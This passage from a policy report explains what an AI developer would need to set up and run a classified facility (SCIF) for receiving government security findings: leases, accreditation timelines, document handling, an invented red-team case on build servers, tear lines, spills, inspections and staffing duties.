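The developer would be building in a busy market. Roeder reports that SCIF projects in JLL's Virginia and Maryland portfolio grew from 298,000 square feet in 2021 to 1.58 million in 2025. He attributes the demand partly to defence spending and partly to upgrades that agencies required at the time.

JLL's portfolio covers only part of the market, so some of the growth may come from JLL winning more business. The upgrades may also have led contractors to do some work sooner, and the May 2026 memorandum removed the common deadline for upgrading. Still, a fivefold increase is large enough that builders with SCIF experience are probably in demand. Area Development warned of longer waits for vault doors and specialised hardware. A San Francisco developer might also have to bring in a builder from the Washington area, where these projects are concentrated.

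The same demand has made secure space easier to rent. Some landlords now build it before they have a tenant, according to Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*. One landlord in Northern Virginia keeps its buildings essentially full. The company Nooks rents out shared classified workspaces near Washington and in Colorado, and was building another in California. So the kind of commercial rental that the Federation of American Scientists wanted the Pentagon to test already exists, at least on a small scale.

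Area Development cautions that some agencies don't let contractors use rented SCIFs, that providers are few and that prices tend to be high. The developer would have to ask its sponsor about a particular room before paying for it. If the sponsor agreed, the developer could rent a room in California and avoid committing $1.5 million or more before it knew how many findings to expect.

### What to settle in the lease

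If the developer rents its offices, most of the money it spends on a SCIF goes into a building it doesn't own. The landlord can refuse the work, charge for undoing it or keep the room when the lease expires. The most detailed advice on this is in *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), from the law firm Holland & Knight. The paper treats the January 2025 memorandum as a new standard for all SCIFs. That part is out of date, but most of the advice on leases doesn't depend on it.

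The developer should first check whether its lease requires the landlord's consent for alterations. A typical office tenant might ask for consent once, before moving in, but a SCIF tenant may have to ask again whenever an agency demands an upgrade. The lawyers therefore suggest getting the landlord to approve such upgrades in advance. Otherwise, an agency could require foil in the walls and the landlord could refuse to allow the work.

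The lawyers want the lease to state who pays for upgrades and maintenance. A landlord that hopes to attract other government contractors might share the cost, since an accredited room can make a building more valuable, but it would have little reason to if it expects the next tenant to be a business that doesn't need such a room, such as an advertising agency.

The landlord may also want the developer to restore the space when the lease ends. The federal government's standard lease waives this duty when an agency is the tenant, but a private company would have to negotiate its own waiver. Without one, the developer might have to pay to remove the steel mesh and shielding it installed.

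A developer with five years left on its lease will get only three years of use from a room that takes two years to open, so it should secure an extension before construction starts. Stolley and colleagues also recommend a right to end the lease if required upgrades prove impossible. An AI developer could ask for a similar right to end the lease if its sponsor withdraws, although a landlord would probably want compensation.

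Secrecy makes these negotiations awkward. Anna Shaffer of JLL told Bisnow that her clients usually leave the word SCIF out of the lease, even though both sides know what the space is for. This makes it harder to follow the advice to assign responsibility for the SCIF explicitly. A lease could probably assign that responsibility without using the word by referring to "security alterations required by a government customer".

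Shaffer also explained that contractors avoid paying for a room they can't use by negotiating the whole lease while bidding for a contract and signing it only after they win. An AI developer that needs a new floor could similarly negotiate a lease and wait for its sponsor's approval before signing. If it already rents the floor, it could do the same with a lease amendment.

### How long accreditation really takes

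Published timetables for the room differ, partly because firms mean different things by accreditation. Cushman & Wakefield allows 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. Stolley and colleagues say accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months. Plante Moran estimates 6 to 18 months for accreditation, excluding planning and construction.

The periods in the last two estimates overlap, because Plante Moran counts design reviews as part of accreditation, and those happen before construction starts. Adding the periods together could give a wait of well over two years, but that would count some of the time twice. Cushman & Wakefield's estimate is easier to use because it covers the whole project, though Plante Moran also warns that some projects take several years.

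Area Development predicted that stricter rules could double accreditation times to between 24 and 36 months. Those rules have not arrived in the form it expected, and Cushman & Wakefield said in 2026 that delivery times were unchanged. A reasonable planning figure for a small room is 12 to 24 months, with some allowance for a slow agency or a difficult building.

### From a sponsor to a first briefing

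The process starts when DCSA accepts an agency's request to sponsor the company. According to Jones, the company then has 20 calendar days to send in its forms and 45 to submit its managers' clearance requests and fingerprints. After that, the timing depends on the government, and Jones found no official figure for how long a facility clearance takes. The number of pending cases fell to 247 in the 2025 fiscal year, from 307 and 482 in earlier counts. The drop is encouraging, but it doesn't show how long any company waited.

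In a briefing for contractors, DCSA (2023) said that slow clearances for key managers and serious foreign ownership problems cause delays. Cooley GO warns that negotiating a remedy for foreign ownership also lengthens the process. OpenAI's estimate of a year or longer therefore still looks sensible for a large AI developer with foreign investors.

An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee now takes an average of 243 days, according to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the final decision 126. Part of the rise from 220 days in 2025 may come from a change in method, because DCSA now averages all its cases instead of concentrating on the fastest.

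Investigations have become faster by the older measure. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations, including those for Top Secret clearances, took 60 days. But DCSA's backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, so applicants in 2027 may wait longer.

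The table combines these figures, using OpenAI's estimate for the company and eight months for each Top Secret clearance. The times for settling foreign ownership and approving access to SCI are guesses, since no agency publishes them. In an early start, the agency lets the engineers apply and reviews plans for the room before DCSA has cleared the company.

| Step | Months after DCSA accepts the sponsorship | Who sets the pace |
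|---|---|---|
| Company forms and managers' applications | 0 to 2 | Mostly the developer |
| Managers' clearances | 2 to 10 | DCSA |
| Remedy for foreign ownership | 1 to 12 | The developer and DCSA |
| Company clearance | About 12 | DCSA |
| Engineers' clearances | 3 to 11 with an early start, otherwise 12 to 20 | DCSA |
| Approval for SCI | Another 1 to 3 | The agency that controls the information |
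| Planning, building and accrediting the room | 3 to 27 with an early start, otherwise 12 to 36 | The developer, its builders and the accrediting agency |

If some of the work began before the company got its clearance, the engineers could read their first finding in a borrowed SCIF 13 to 15 months after the company found a sponsor, and the company's own room would open after 15 to 27 months. If all the work waited for the clearance, the borrowed room would take 21 to 23 months and the company's own room 24 to 36. A developer that found a sponsor in January 2027 could therefore hold the first briefing in its own room between April 2028 and January 2030.

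Building a room therefore adds between almost nothing and 15 months to the wait for the company and its engineers to be cleared, which takes at least a year even without a room. This counts in favour of the on-site view. But the added delay is close to nothing only if an agency is willing to spend time on a company it may later find ineligible, and the developer is willing to risk a good part of $1.5 million on a room that may never open.

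Hiring engineers who already hold clearances would save some time. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes about two days to accept an existing clearance when someone moves within the Department of War's system. The new engineers would still need approval for the right compartments, and they would take months to learn the developer's systems. Existing clearances could save time with managers too, but a chief executive whose clearance lapsed more than two years ago has to start again.

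The DHS programmes for individuals in the private sector could be even faster, because the company itself doesn't need a clearance. If DHS or another agency agreed to sponsor the chief security officer, that person might receive a first classified warning in a government office after nine or ten months.

### Whether the findings would still be useful

AI developers release new models several times a year. If a developer started looking for a SCIF on the day officials found a flaw in one of its models, it would probably have replaced that model several times before its engineers could read the full report at the office.

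How much this matters depends on the finding. A warning that a foreign intelligence service has recruited an employee, or has tampered with a supplier's network equipment, could stay useful for years. So could a red team's account of how it moved from one system to another, if the developer keeps rebuilding its systems on the same basic design. Findings like these are the best reason to have a permanent room.

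The developer needs an arrangement for handling urgent findings before the room opens. It could agree with its sponsor on a government office for early briefings and a way to send simple instructions to uncleared engineers. It would need both anyway if construction were delayed.

### Money or delay

For OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer of that size, delay is a bigger obstacle than cost. A few million dollars over five years would hardly affect their plans. They could spend more on better lawyers, cleared recruits and a builder experienced with these facilities, but most of that would save only weeks or months. They can't pay DCSA to decide a case sooner, and they can't make an agency sponsor them.

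For a start-up with 40 employees, two million dollars might be a large part of the budget. Its security team might have three people, one of whom would have to run the SCIF. A small defence contractor can hope to win work that will pay for its room, but a small AI developer that wants only security findings might never earn revenue from one. Borrowing or renting a room makes much more sense for such a developer.

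A large developer can also limit its risk by paying for the design first. At the Pentagon's rate of 9%, plans for a $1.5 million room would cost about $135,000. If the accrediting official approved them, the developer could wait to build until its engineers had read findings elsewhere for a few months. The room would open later than if the developer had built it at once, but by then the developer would know whether it was getting four findings a year or forty.

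## How classified material is handled at a company site, and what may leave the room

The engineers in the San Francisco example would read a finding inside the SCIF and repair the company's systems outside it. The report stays in the room, and the rules for notes, computers and conversation determine how they can use what they remember of it.

The NISPOM rule sets the minimum for all classified material at a company. For SCI, according to the eCFR, contractors must also follow the intelligence agencies' directives and standards, and an agency can set stricter terms in the contract. The NSA could therefore ask the developer for more than the minimum described here. The U.S. Army's *Regulatory Guidance*, a list of security rules, includes the Pentagon's three-volume SCI manual, whose first volume covers information and computer systems.

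### From delivery to destruction

A classified report normally arrives by approved courier or over a secure network. Its markings show its classification level, which parts are classified, who classified them and how long they stay classified. Contractors must mark their own classified documents the same way under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.14 Marking requirements*. Engineers should check the marks on individual paragraphs first, because an unclassified paragraph may contain something their colleagues can use.

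The company must then track the report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information* sets its strictest rules for Top Secret material. The company appoints control officials, who number each item, get a receipt whenever it changes hands and take an inventory every year. Files on an approved classified computer may not need individual numbers if the company can show that it controls them another way.

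At the end of each day, somebody checks that the material is locked up. The combination to the safe needs the same protection as the most sensitive thing inside it, so nobody may save it in the company's ordinary password manager. The company must also try to detect people carrying classified material in or out, usually through occasional bag searches. It must plan for emergencies too, and in San Francisco the plan should cover an earthquake, because the company has to tell the government promptly if it can no longer protect the material.

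A photocopy carries the same markings as the original and needs the same protection. The company must destroy duplicates as soon as practical.

The company needs the contracting agency's written permission before Top Secret material leaves the site. With DCSA's approval, it can use certain overnight delivery firms to send Secret documents. SCI generally travels only with specially approved couriers or over approved networks. An employee who carries classified papers on a passenger flight needs a letter of authorisation and an inventory. Airport staff may X-ray the package but not open it.

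Two authorised people must destroy each Top Secret item, and the company keeps a record of the destruction for two years. The equipment has to meet government standards, so an office shredder can't be used.

### Who owns the report and who may hear about it

When a classified contract ends, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification* requires the contractor to return everything the government supplied and everything the contractor produced for delivery to the government. The contractor may keep copies for two years unless the agency objects. To keep them longer, it must identify the material and give a reason, such as its usefulness for another government contract.

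The retention period ends early if DCSA terminates the company's clearance. If the company received the material outside a specific contract, for example at a classified meeting, it has only one year to return or destroy it. A developer that receives threat information through a partnership with no specific contract could therefore have to give up its copy before it finishes rebuilding the affected system.

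While the developer has the report, it may show it only to cleared employees who need it for work on a classified contract. Sharing it with anyone else usually requires permission:

- Another federal agency may see it only if the agency that controls the information agrees. If the NSA warned the developer about an intruder, the developer could not simply hand the report to the FBI.
- Another contractor may see it only for the contracting agency's purposes. The developer can't warn a rival AI company on its own initiative.
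- Foreign nationals may not see it unless the contract provides for this and the responsible agency agrees in writing. For SCI, the director of national intelligence has to agree.
- Outside lawyers may not see it without specific authorisation, even if customers are suing the developer over the break-in that the report describes.

The developer also needs approval to publish most *unclassified* information about a classified contract. It can usually disclose the contract's existence, general subject and value without approval. AI developers publish reports on the safety and security of their models, and the agency would have to approve any paragraph about the findings of a classified red-team exercise before it appeared in one.

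### Notes, summaries and code

Only an authorised government official can decide that new information is classified. Company employees perform derivative classification when they restate, paraphrase or put into a new form something the government has already classified. The new document takes the source's classification. Its writer must add their name, the source and a declassification date, and needs training at least every two years.

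"New form" is broad enough to include computer code. A script that searches for a classified attack method expresses that method just as a written description does. The same goes for a diagram, a test case or a question typed into an AI assistant. If only a small part of a document is classified, the writer should put that part in a classified addendum where possible, so the rest can circulate normally.

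The US government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Information that a company creates outside a classified contract can be classified only if it also incorporates classified material to which the company already had access. The developer's server logs therefore don't become classified just because a red team has broken into the server.

A selection of log entries might be classified even if the log is not. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive that they don't reveal separately. If an engineer picks out six log entries and labels them as traces of a classified method, that page is probably classified, although the same six entries remain unclassified in the log.

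An employee who isn't sure whether material is classified must protect it as if it were and ask the interested agency to decide. This is safe but could be slow, so a developer that expects many such questions should agree with its sponsor on who will answer them.

### Computers in the room

Each classified computer system needs its own authorisation. For collateral information, the company sends DCSA a description of the system and its security controls, and DCSA's specialists review it. For SCI, the responsible intelligence agency approves the system under its own rules. Changes to a classified system can require a new review, even those that engineers usually make in minutes, such as adding a server.

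These computers stay separate from the company's network and the internet. If the NSA wants to send reports electronically, the room also needs a link protected by government-approved encryption, and probably an account for controlling the encryption material. For that account, the company must appoint a manager and an alternate, both US citizens. The eCFR text requires both of them and the facility security officer to hold final clearances, so interim clearances would not be enough to set up the account.

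The separation forces engineers to move data by hand. They can usually copy unclassified logs onto a new disc, scan it for malicious software and take it into the room. Once the disc has been in a classified machine, it normally stays in the room.

Moving an unclassified file back out takes more care, because it could contain hidden text, old versions or fragments of other data. The *DSS Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2018), written for contractors by DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, has an appendix on "assured file transfer", in which a trained person uses an approved procedure to check the file before it leaves. A room handling a few findings a year might do better to avoid electronic transfers out and have somebody retype two approved sentences outside the room.

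Hosted services could reduce how much equipment a company has to run. Amazon's cloud division opened a Secret-level service to industry on 30 June 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). A developer could in principle use such a service to search large sets of logs for something classified Secret. The developer would still need a clearance, an approved connection and a suitable place for the terminal.

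The service would be much less useful for the findings that require a SCIF. A system approved only for Secret information can't hold a Top Secret report, and it can hold a compartmented Secret report only if the intelligence agencies have separately approved it for SCI. A developer that doesn't yet know how agencies will mark their findings can't assume that a Secret cloud will replace the computers in its room.

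### An invented red-team finding

The following case is invented, and its attack method is deliberately simple. An NSA red team attacks the developer's build servers, which turn source code into the programs that run on the company's other machines. When the team sends three ordinary-looking requests in an unusual order, a server wrongly treats the team's computer as a trusted one. The NSA uses the same method against foreign networks, so it classifies the order of the requests as Top Secret, places it in a compartment, and briefs two cleared engineers in the developer's SCIF.

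The engineers may take notes, but the notes are classified too. They date the notes, mark each page with its level and the words "WORKING PAPERS", and lock them in the safe. They must destroy the notes when they no longer need them, and give any they still have after 180 days the full markings of a finished document. Neither engineer may put a reminder on a laptop upstairs, even in private shorthand, because it would still record the method.

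The engineers will next want to know whether anyone else has used the method against the company. They are allowed to search the company's own logs, but many log systems record every search, and uncleared administrators can read those records. Searching for the three requests in the right order would put the secret into an unclassified system.

A broad search is safer. One engineer could ask for all connections to the build servers since March, a routine request for a security engineer, and look through the results without writing down why. If there are too many results to read through, the engineers could copy the logs into the SCIF and run the exact search on the classified computer. The company should consider how much storage this would take before asking the agency to approve that computer. The public rules don't discuss log searches, so the engineers should agree on a method with the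 NSA before they leave the briefing.

If somebody used the same three requests on 9 May, the engineers would have evidence of a real break-in, but explaining how they recognised it would reveal the method. They would need the NSA's help to tell the company's incident team that builds made since 9 May are suspect.

The repair ticket, a short work order for other engineers, can be honest without being complete. It might read: "Allow connections to the build servers only from listed machines. Replace all build credentials by Friday. High priority." It should not mention the requests, the briefing or the NSA unless officials have agreed that those words are unclassified. Even a plain instruction derived from a classified report needs checking against the agency's guidance, because it may reveal more than its author realises.

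### When the repair gives the secret away

The quickest repair in this example would be a rule that refuses those three requests in that order. An engineer could write it in an afternoon, but anyone who read the code would learn the method. The code would be classified, so the company couldn't put it on the ordinary servers where it is needed.

A broader repair, which might take two weeks, would replace the way the servers decide which machines to trust. Uncleared colleagues could write most of it, review it and install it, and it might also stop attacks that the red team never tried. If the flaw is dangerous enough, the company could shut off outside access to the build servers until the repair is installed, though this would leave some employees unable to work.

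Even a broad repair may reveal the flaw. Attackers often compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a repair fixed. If only a single check changed, they would know where to look, but they would learn less if the whole component were replaced. The two engineers have a worse problem if the flaw is in open-source software that other companies use, because a public repair would warn everyone who hasn't installed it and a private repair would leave the other companies exposed. The NSA would have to decide what the engineers can publish.

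Code review is a smaller complication, because many software companies require a second engineer to approve each change, and that engineer may reasonably ask why this one is so urgent. The two cleared engineers could avoid that question by reviewing each other's work. If an uncleared colleague guesses the reason, or an AI code review tool's output suggests it, the cleared engineers must not confirm it.

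The developer could also ask an uncleared team to do a general audit of the build servers. If that team found the weakness without any hint about the method, it could probably discuss the discovery freely, assuming the audit wasn't part of a classified contract. The developer should clear this plan with the NSA first, because the discovery wouldn't be independent if the instructions steered the team towards three particular requests.

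### Tear lines and changes of classification

Officials can avoid much of this by releasing a tear line, an extract that leaves out the source and method. Intelligence Community Directive 209, issued in 2012, covers how agencies produce them. For the invented case, an unclassified tear line might be:

> An attacker outside the build network can gain trusted access to the build servers. Restrict connections to listed machines, replace all build credentials, and check programs built since 9 May.

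With those two sentences, the developer's whole infrastructure team could start work the same afternoon. The team still wouldn't know the order of the requests, so it couldn't test the repair against the original attack. The cleared engineers could suggest a test harmless enough to run outside the facility, or the red team could return and try the attack again.

The cleared engineers are well placed to draft the tear line because they know what their colleagues need. They can't release it themselves, because a paraphrase of classified information remains classified until an authorised official decides otherwise. The best time to ask for approval is during the briefing, while someone who can approve the wording, or knows who can, is in the room.

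A formal change of classification would open the method to more employees. If the NSA took the method out of its compartment and lowered it to Secret, any employee with a Secret clearance and a need to know could read the report, and the company could keep it in an approved safe outside the SCIF. If the NSA declassified the method, all the engineers could use it once the company had replaced the old markings, but the company would still need approval to publish it. A contractor can't declassify a document on its own, even after the declassification date printed on it.

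A developer that thinks a finding is classified unnecessarily can challenge the decision. It first raises the matter with the contracting agency and, if that fails, submits a formal written challenge. If it gets no written answer within 60 days, it asks DCSA for help, and after 120 days it can appeal to an interagency panel. The government may not punish a contractor for making a challenge. The procedure is useful for recurring disputes about what agencies classify, but four months is far too long to leave a build server vulnerable.

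It would be better to settle what is classified before the exercise starts. The contract's DD Form 254 has to identify the elements that need protection, and the government can let the contractor help draft it. The developer could propose that weaknesses in its own systems are unclassified by default and that only the red team's methods are classified. An agency might refuse when describing a weakness would reveal the method, but even a partial agreement would save the engineers from negotiating every repair ticket.

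If officials later decide that an unclassified tear line revealed too much, they can classify it. The developer would then have to mark its copies, notify everyone who received the text and move the affected records to approved systems. That would be a large job if 300 engineers already had the text on their laptops.

### When classified information spills

A spill happens when classified information reaches a system or place not approved for it. In the invented case, one engineer might forget for a moment and mention the three requests in a company chat channel. The usual response has four parts:

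1. The person who notices tells the facility security officer without repeating the information.
2. The company isolates the affected systems, stops further copying and works out who saw the message.
3. It reports the suspected compromise to DCSA or, for SCI, to the agency responsible for the room.
4. It cleans or destroys the affected equipment by a method that the government accepts.

People often want to delete the message immediately, which may be right, but deleting it before anyone has recorded where it went can make the rest of the cleanup harder. The Defense Security Service manual has separate appendices for cleaning up spills and for sanitising storage media, which suggests how much work one classified sentence can create.

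Removing classified information posted in a company chat channel takes more work when more systems are connected to it. If the channel has 60 members, each with a laptop and a phone, the message may have reached 120 devices. Copies may also exist in email notifications, the search index, backups and an AI assistant that summarises conversations. If another company runs the chat service, the developer can't wipe that company's drives itself and may have to explain, without disclosing the secret, why it wants the data removed.

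A spill into code can be harder to clean up. The systems programmers use to track changes keep old versions, so a deleted line remains in the earlier ones. Every engineer who downloaded the code may have a full copy of its history, and automated tests may have made more copies. To remove the line completely, the company may have to rewrite the shared history and replace everyone's copy, which interrupts work unrelated to the finding.

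Spills of classified text into AI training data are the least settled case. Some developers could plausibly train models on their own code or internal conversations. If the company catches the spill before training starts, it can remove the text from every copy of the data set. After training, the model might reproduce the text if asked the right question. A sentence that appeared once is less likely to come out than one repeated many times, but no method of making a model forget a sentence is reliable enough for the company to promise that it is gone. The cautious response would be to return to a version of the model from before the spill and repeat the later training without the classified text, which could cost far more than the SCIF.

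DCSA doesn't appear to have published a procedure for this. A developer can lower the risk with little effort by excluding the cleared engineers' chat channels, tickets and code from training data before the first briefing. It should also turn off AI assistants that read those engineers' screens or messages automatically.

Even if its engineers make no mistakes, an AI developer may well collect leaked classified documents among the enormous amounts of text it gathers from the public internet. Leaked information remains classified, and a contractor must notify the government if an employee downloads it. The rule was written for employees at computers, and it is unclear how DCSA would apply it to an automated program that gathers web pages. A developer applying for a clearance should raise the question with DCSA before an inspector brings it up.

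### What inspectors find

Spills are the most common security violation at cleared companies. *Industrial Security* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, reports that DCSA had 815 contractor security violations on record during the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly 60% of them, or about 480, were spills, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. Contractors and DCSA had resolved 576 of the 815 by September 2025.

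Contractors reported most of the violations themselves, so a company with good monitoring may report more spills than a careless one. The total is best read as a minimum.

DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews in the same year. In September 2025 it had on record 1,032 open vulnerabilities, or exploitable weaknesses in companies' security programmes, most of which were administrative failures.

| Kind of weakness | Open cases | Share |
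|---|---|---|
| Security procedures | 231 | 22.4% |
| Training and briefings | 204 | 19.8% |
| Deciding and recording who may have access | 162 | 15.7% |
| Reporting to the government | 137 | 13.3% |
| Security of classified computer systems | 111 | 10.8% |
| All others | 187 | 18.1% |

The first four rows account for 71% of the cases and mostly concern people following procedures and keeping records. An AI developer could therefore have trouble even if its computer security is as strong as it might expect. A skilled security engineer who never files foreign travel reports is still a problem for DCSA, and a young company that prides itself on having few procedures may have many such engineers.

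About 78% of the open vulnerabilities were no more than 90 days old, so most companies don't seem to leave known problems for long. Unknown problems are more worrying because DCSA carries out less than 40% of its required inspections, according to GAO. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late. The agency had 329 industrial security field staff for more than 12,500 cleared facilities, or about 38 facilities each.

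A developer that borrows a room will probably have even less contact with DCSA. A national centre oversees about 5,000 companies that keep no classified material on site. Participants in all 12 of GAO's focus groups with DCSA's regional staff complained that the centre had too few people and did little to reduce risk. With fewer inspections, a company new to classified work could repeat the same mistake for a year before anyone noticed.

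These figures mainly describe collateral material, and no comparable public count seems to exist for SCIFs. SCIF staff may be more careful than the average contractor, but the most common failure, putting classified information on the wrong computer, can happen to anyone who returns from a secure room to an ordinary desk.

### What a finding is still worth outside

How useful a finding remains outside the room depends on what the company wants to do with it. In the invented case, the developer could probably fix the vulnerability using only the tear line, but it would have much more trouble finding out who else had exploited it.

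| What the developer wants to do | What has to leave the room | How much its uncleared staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the attack | An instruction to restrict access and replace credentials | Most of the work |
| Check that the repair works | A harmless test, if officials approve one | Some of it, with help from the red team |
| Look for earlier break-ins | A date or list of suspect programs | Follow up, after cleared engineers find the trace |
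| Watch for the same method in future | The method itself | Very little |
| Avoid the flaw in new systems | A general design rule | A good deal, if the rule is broad enough |

A room on site is better for the last two rows, because cleared engineers could run the exact search on fresh copies of the logs every week, which would be tedious in a borrowed room across the city. For the first row, a borrowed room and a well-written tear line would work almost as well.

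The report's value to the company also falls as cleared staff leave. Suppose that two years later both cleared engineers have moved to other companies, and the developer has returned the report because the contract ended. A new engineer, asked to speed up the build servers, finds an inconvenient restriction and an old ticket that doesn't explain it. Unless a design rule or a cleared colleague gives the engineer a reason to keep the restriction, the company may remove it and reintroduce the same vulnerability.

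## How guards, staff and the security operations team would work differently

The eight cleared engineers in the San Francisco example would have to run their room as well as read classified material there. The developer's guards can do some of the work of running it, but most of that work requires people who are read in. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) manual sets the basic routine, and the accrediting official can add to it.

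### Opening, closing and getting in

The first engineer to arrive opens the combination lock and has at most 30 seconds to switch off the alarm. The last to leave checks the safes and desks, switches the alarm on and locks the door. The company records both people's names. It should change the combination when someone who knows it no longer needs access, and keep a copy of the new one in a different SCIF. A company with only one SCIF would have to arrange with its sponsor to store the copy elsewhere.

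NCSC considers the ideal daytime control to be someone at the entrance who knows the people coming in by sight. If nobody can watch the entrance, the door needs an automatic system that checks two of the following: a badge, a PIN, and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. For a room with few users and one entrance, the official can approve a simpler keypad lock, which would suit this room.

The developer can't simply add a SCIF's door to its office badge system, because the administrators of a SCIF's access system must be read in, and the equipment running the system's software must sit in the SCIF or in an area controlled at the Secret level. Anyone who holds the SCIF's door for a colleague, as is polite in most offices, must first verify that the colleague is allowed in.

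### Alarms and guards

An empty SCIF must have its alarm on. If the alarm goes off, guards have 15 minutes to respond, or five if the SCIF has open storage without security in depth. Everyone must treat the alarm as a break-in until somebody has explained it.

The guards protect the room until someone who is read in arrives, which must normally happen within 60 minutes of the alarm. That person must search the inside, look for the cause and reset the system before the guards leave. One of the eight engineers therefore has to be on call, within an hour of the office, whenever the room is empty, so an engineer who lives in Sacramento probably couldn't take a turn.

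| Task | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Patrol the floor and watch a camera outside the door | Existing guards |
| Answer an alarm, look for damage and protect the room | Existing guards, under a written agreement |
| Monitor the alarm signals | Staff eligible for a Secret clearance |
| Switch the alarm on or off, or reset it | People who are read in |
| Search the room after an alarm | People who are read in |
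| Repair the alarm | A technician, with an escort unless cleared and read in |

Under the requirement in the third row, the desk where the developer's guards now watch the building's alarms may not qualify as the monitoring station. The station must also meet an industry standard for protecting classified material, so the developer would probably buy monitoring from a cleared alarm company.

The rules for collateral material are less strict. Under the eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information*, guards from an alarm company need clearances only if they have both the means and the duty to enter the protected area. Response teams must meet the time limit in 80% of cases, and DCSA can allow 30 minutes for Top Secret material if traffic or distance makes 15 impossible. A company with a Top Secret document in an approved safe may not need an alarm, because a separate storage rule in the eCFR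 allows an employee with at least a Secret clearance to check the safe every two hours instead.

A broken alarm would be hard on such a small group. Read-in staff must occupy the SCIF day and night until the system works again, unless the official has approved another procedure. A technician must start work within four hours, but if a spare part doesn't arrive until Monday, the engineers could have to split 48 hours in the room over a weekend, or six hours each. NCSC also allows guards to watch the outside continuously instead. The developer should get the official to approve that option in the emergency plan before the room opens.

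### Visitors, phones and emergencies

Visitors show government identification and sign a log with their name, organisation, citizenship and reason for visiting. The company keeps the log for two years. A cleared escort must watch uncleared visitors the whole time, and a light or sign warns everyone else to put documents away and stop classified conversations. The security officer decides how many visitors one escort can handle. Engineers might find it easier to empty their own bins than to escort a cleaner every evening, but someone would still have to escort maintenance workers, such as the sprinkler technician.

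Employees' own smartphones stay outside. NCSC sorts portable devices by risk, and the official can admit low-risk ones, such as calculators and receive-only pagers, without special precautions. Anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, including smartwatches and wireless headphones, is high-risk. The official may admit high-risk devices only if they belong to the government or the contractor, are used for official business and have protections that reduce the risk to low. Medical devices such as hearing aids go through a separate review.

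Anyone allowed to bring in a medium- or high-risk device must sign an agreement that lets the government seize and examine it. A developer may not want that to happen to a work phone containing company secrets. But without phones, engineers in the room will be hard to reach during a cyberattack, so it needs an approved desk telephone or, if the official agrees, a pager.

The company must post notices that people entering or leaving may be searched. Under the eCFR text, it must limit searches to places where classified work happens and get legal advice when it writes the search procedure. It may choose people to search at random. The developer's guards could carry out the searches, provided they know to stop reading and call the security officer if they find a document with classification markings.

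The emergency plan has to cover fire, natural disaster, civil unrest and alarm failure, and everyone who uses the room must know it. The company holds a drill at least once a year. Firefighters may enter without clearances, but the staff escort them as far as practical, and any firefighter who sees something classified signs a statement about it afterwards.

Guards also need instructions for admitting government inspectors, who sometimes arrive at short notice or outside working hours and must get in without delay if they have the right clearances. The developer should agree its procedures with its own official rather than copy another contractor's, because officials differ over the rules, as the designers Bonham and Brown also found in *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*.

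### Duties that follow staff out of the room

Cleared employees have to report certain events in their private lives. ODNI's Security Executive Agent Directive 3 lists most of them, including foreign travel, close relationships with foreign nationals, arrests, serious money problems and approaches from anyone seeking classified information. People with Top Secret access must also report other matters, including foreign bank accounts and foreign housemates. Travel on US government business is exempt, but employees would probably have to report a trip to an AI conference in Vienna. They should do so before leaving, and an agency that controls SCI may require them to get its approval.

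DCSA also checks cleared people continuously through automated searches of criminal, financial and other records. Investigators used to repeat their checks only every five or ten years. If an engineer forgets to report an arrest, the security officer may still find out and ask about it.

People who sign the nondisclosure agreement for SCI also promise, for life, to submit some of their writing to the agency for review before showing it to anyone not authorised to see it. This covers anything that contains SCI, might be derived from it or describes activities related to it. The agency has 30 working days to respond. A paper on faster model training wouldn't normally need review, but a conference talk on how foreign hackers attack AI companies probably would, and the speaker could wait six weeks for an answer.

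The company must run an insider threat programme. The NISPOM rule requires it to combine information from departments such as personnel and computer security that might show a cleared employee is a risk. It must monitor what people do on classified computers, and train every cleared employee before they get access and once a year afterwards. It must report adverse information about cleared employees to the government, but not rumours.

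This could cause trouble at a company where engineers are used to arguing openly with management. If employees think that criticising a military contract will go into a security file, they may stop, or refuse to apply for a clearance. The developer should write down what the programme looks for, such as copying classified files for no apparent reason, and state that this does not include signing an open letter about company policy.

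### Foreign colleagues and discrimination law

AI developers employ many people from abroad, and cleared engineers can keep working with them. The directive's rules on foreign contacts mainly concern personal ties, so an engineer doesn't normally have to report a design meeting with a French colleague, but would have to report becoming that colleague's housemate or close friend. Such a report gives the government information about somebody who never applied for a clearance, and the company should explain this to all its staff before any engineer has to file one.

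Two federal laws limit how the developer may choose people to work in the room. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over refugees, many permanent residents and certain other workers when hiring or firing. Both laws exempt genuine security requirements, so the developer may reserve a job that needs a clearance for people who can get one.

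The exceptions don't cover the rest of the security team. The developer can't reject permanent residents for ordinary jobs to get more candidates for future clearances, or pass over a naturalised citizen born in China because a manager expects the investigation to be slow. Even a real legal duty, such as complying with export controls, doesn't excuse careless hiring rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export control checks on workers' citizenship had gone too far.

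The insider-threat programme needs the same care. Monitoring everyone with access to a sensitive system is much easier to justify than monitoring only the Chinese engineers. The developer should also avoid making a clearance an informal condition for promotion. If the eight cleared engineers get all the interesting work on foreign hackers, their uncleared colleagues may reasonably conclude that they have no future in the team.

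### When only some of the team know why

The security operations team watches the company's networks, investigates alerts and responds to break-ins. Suppose it has 20 members, including three of the eight cleared engineers.

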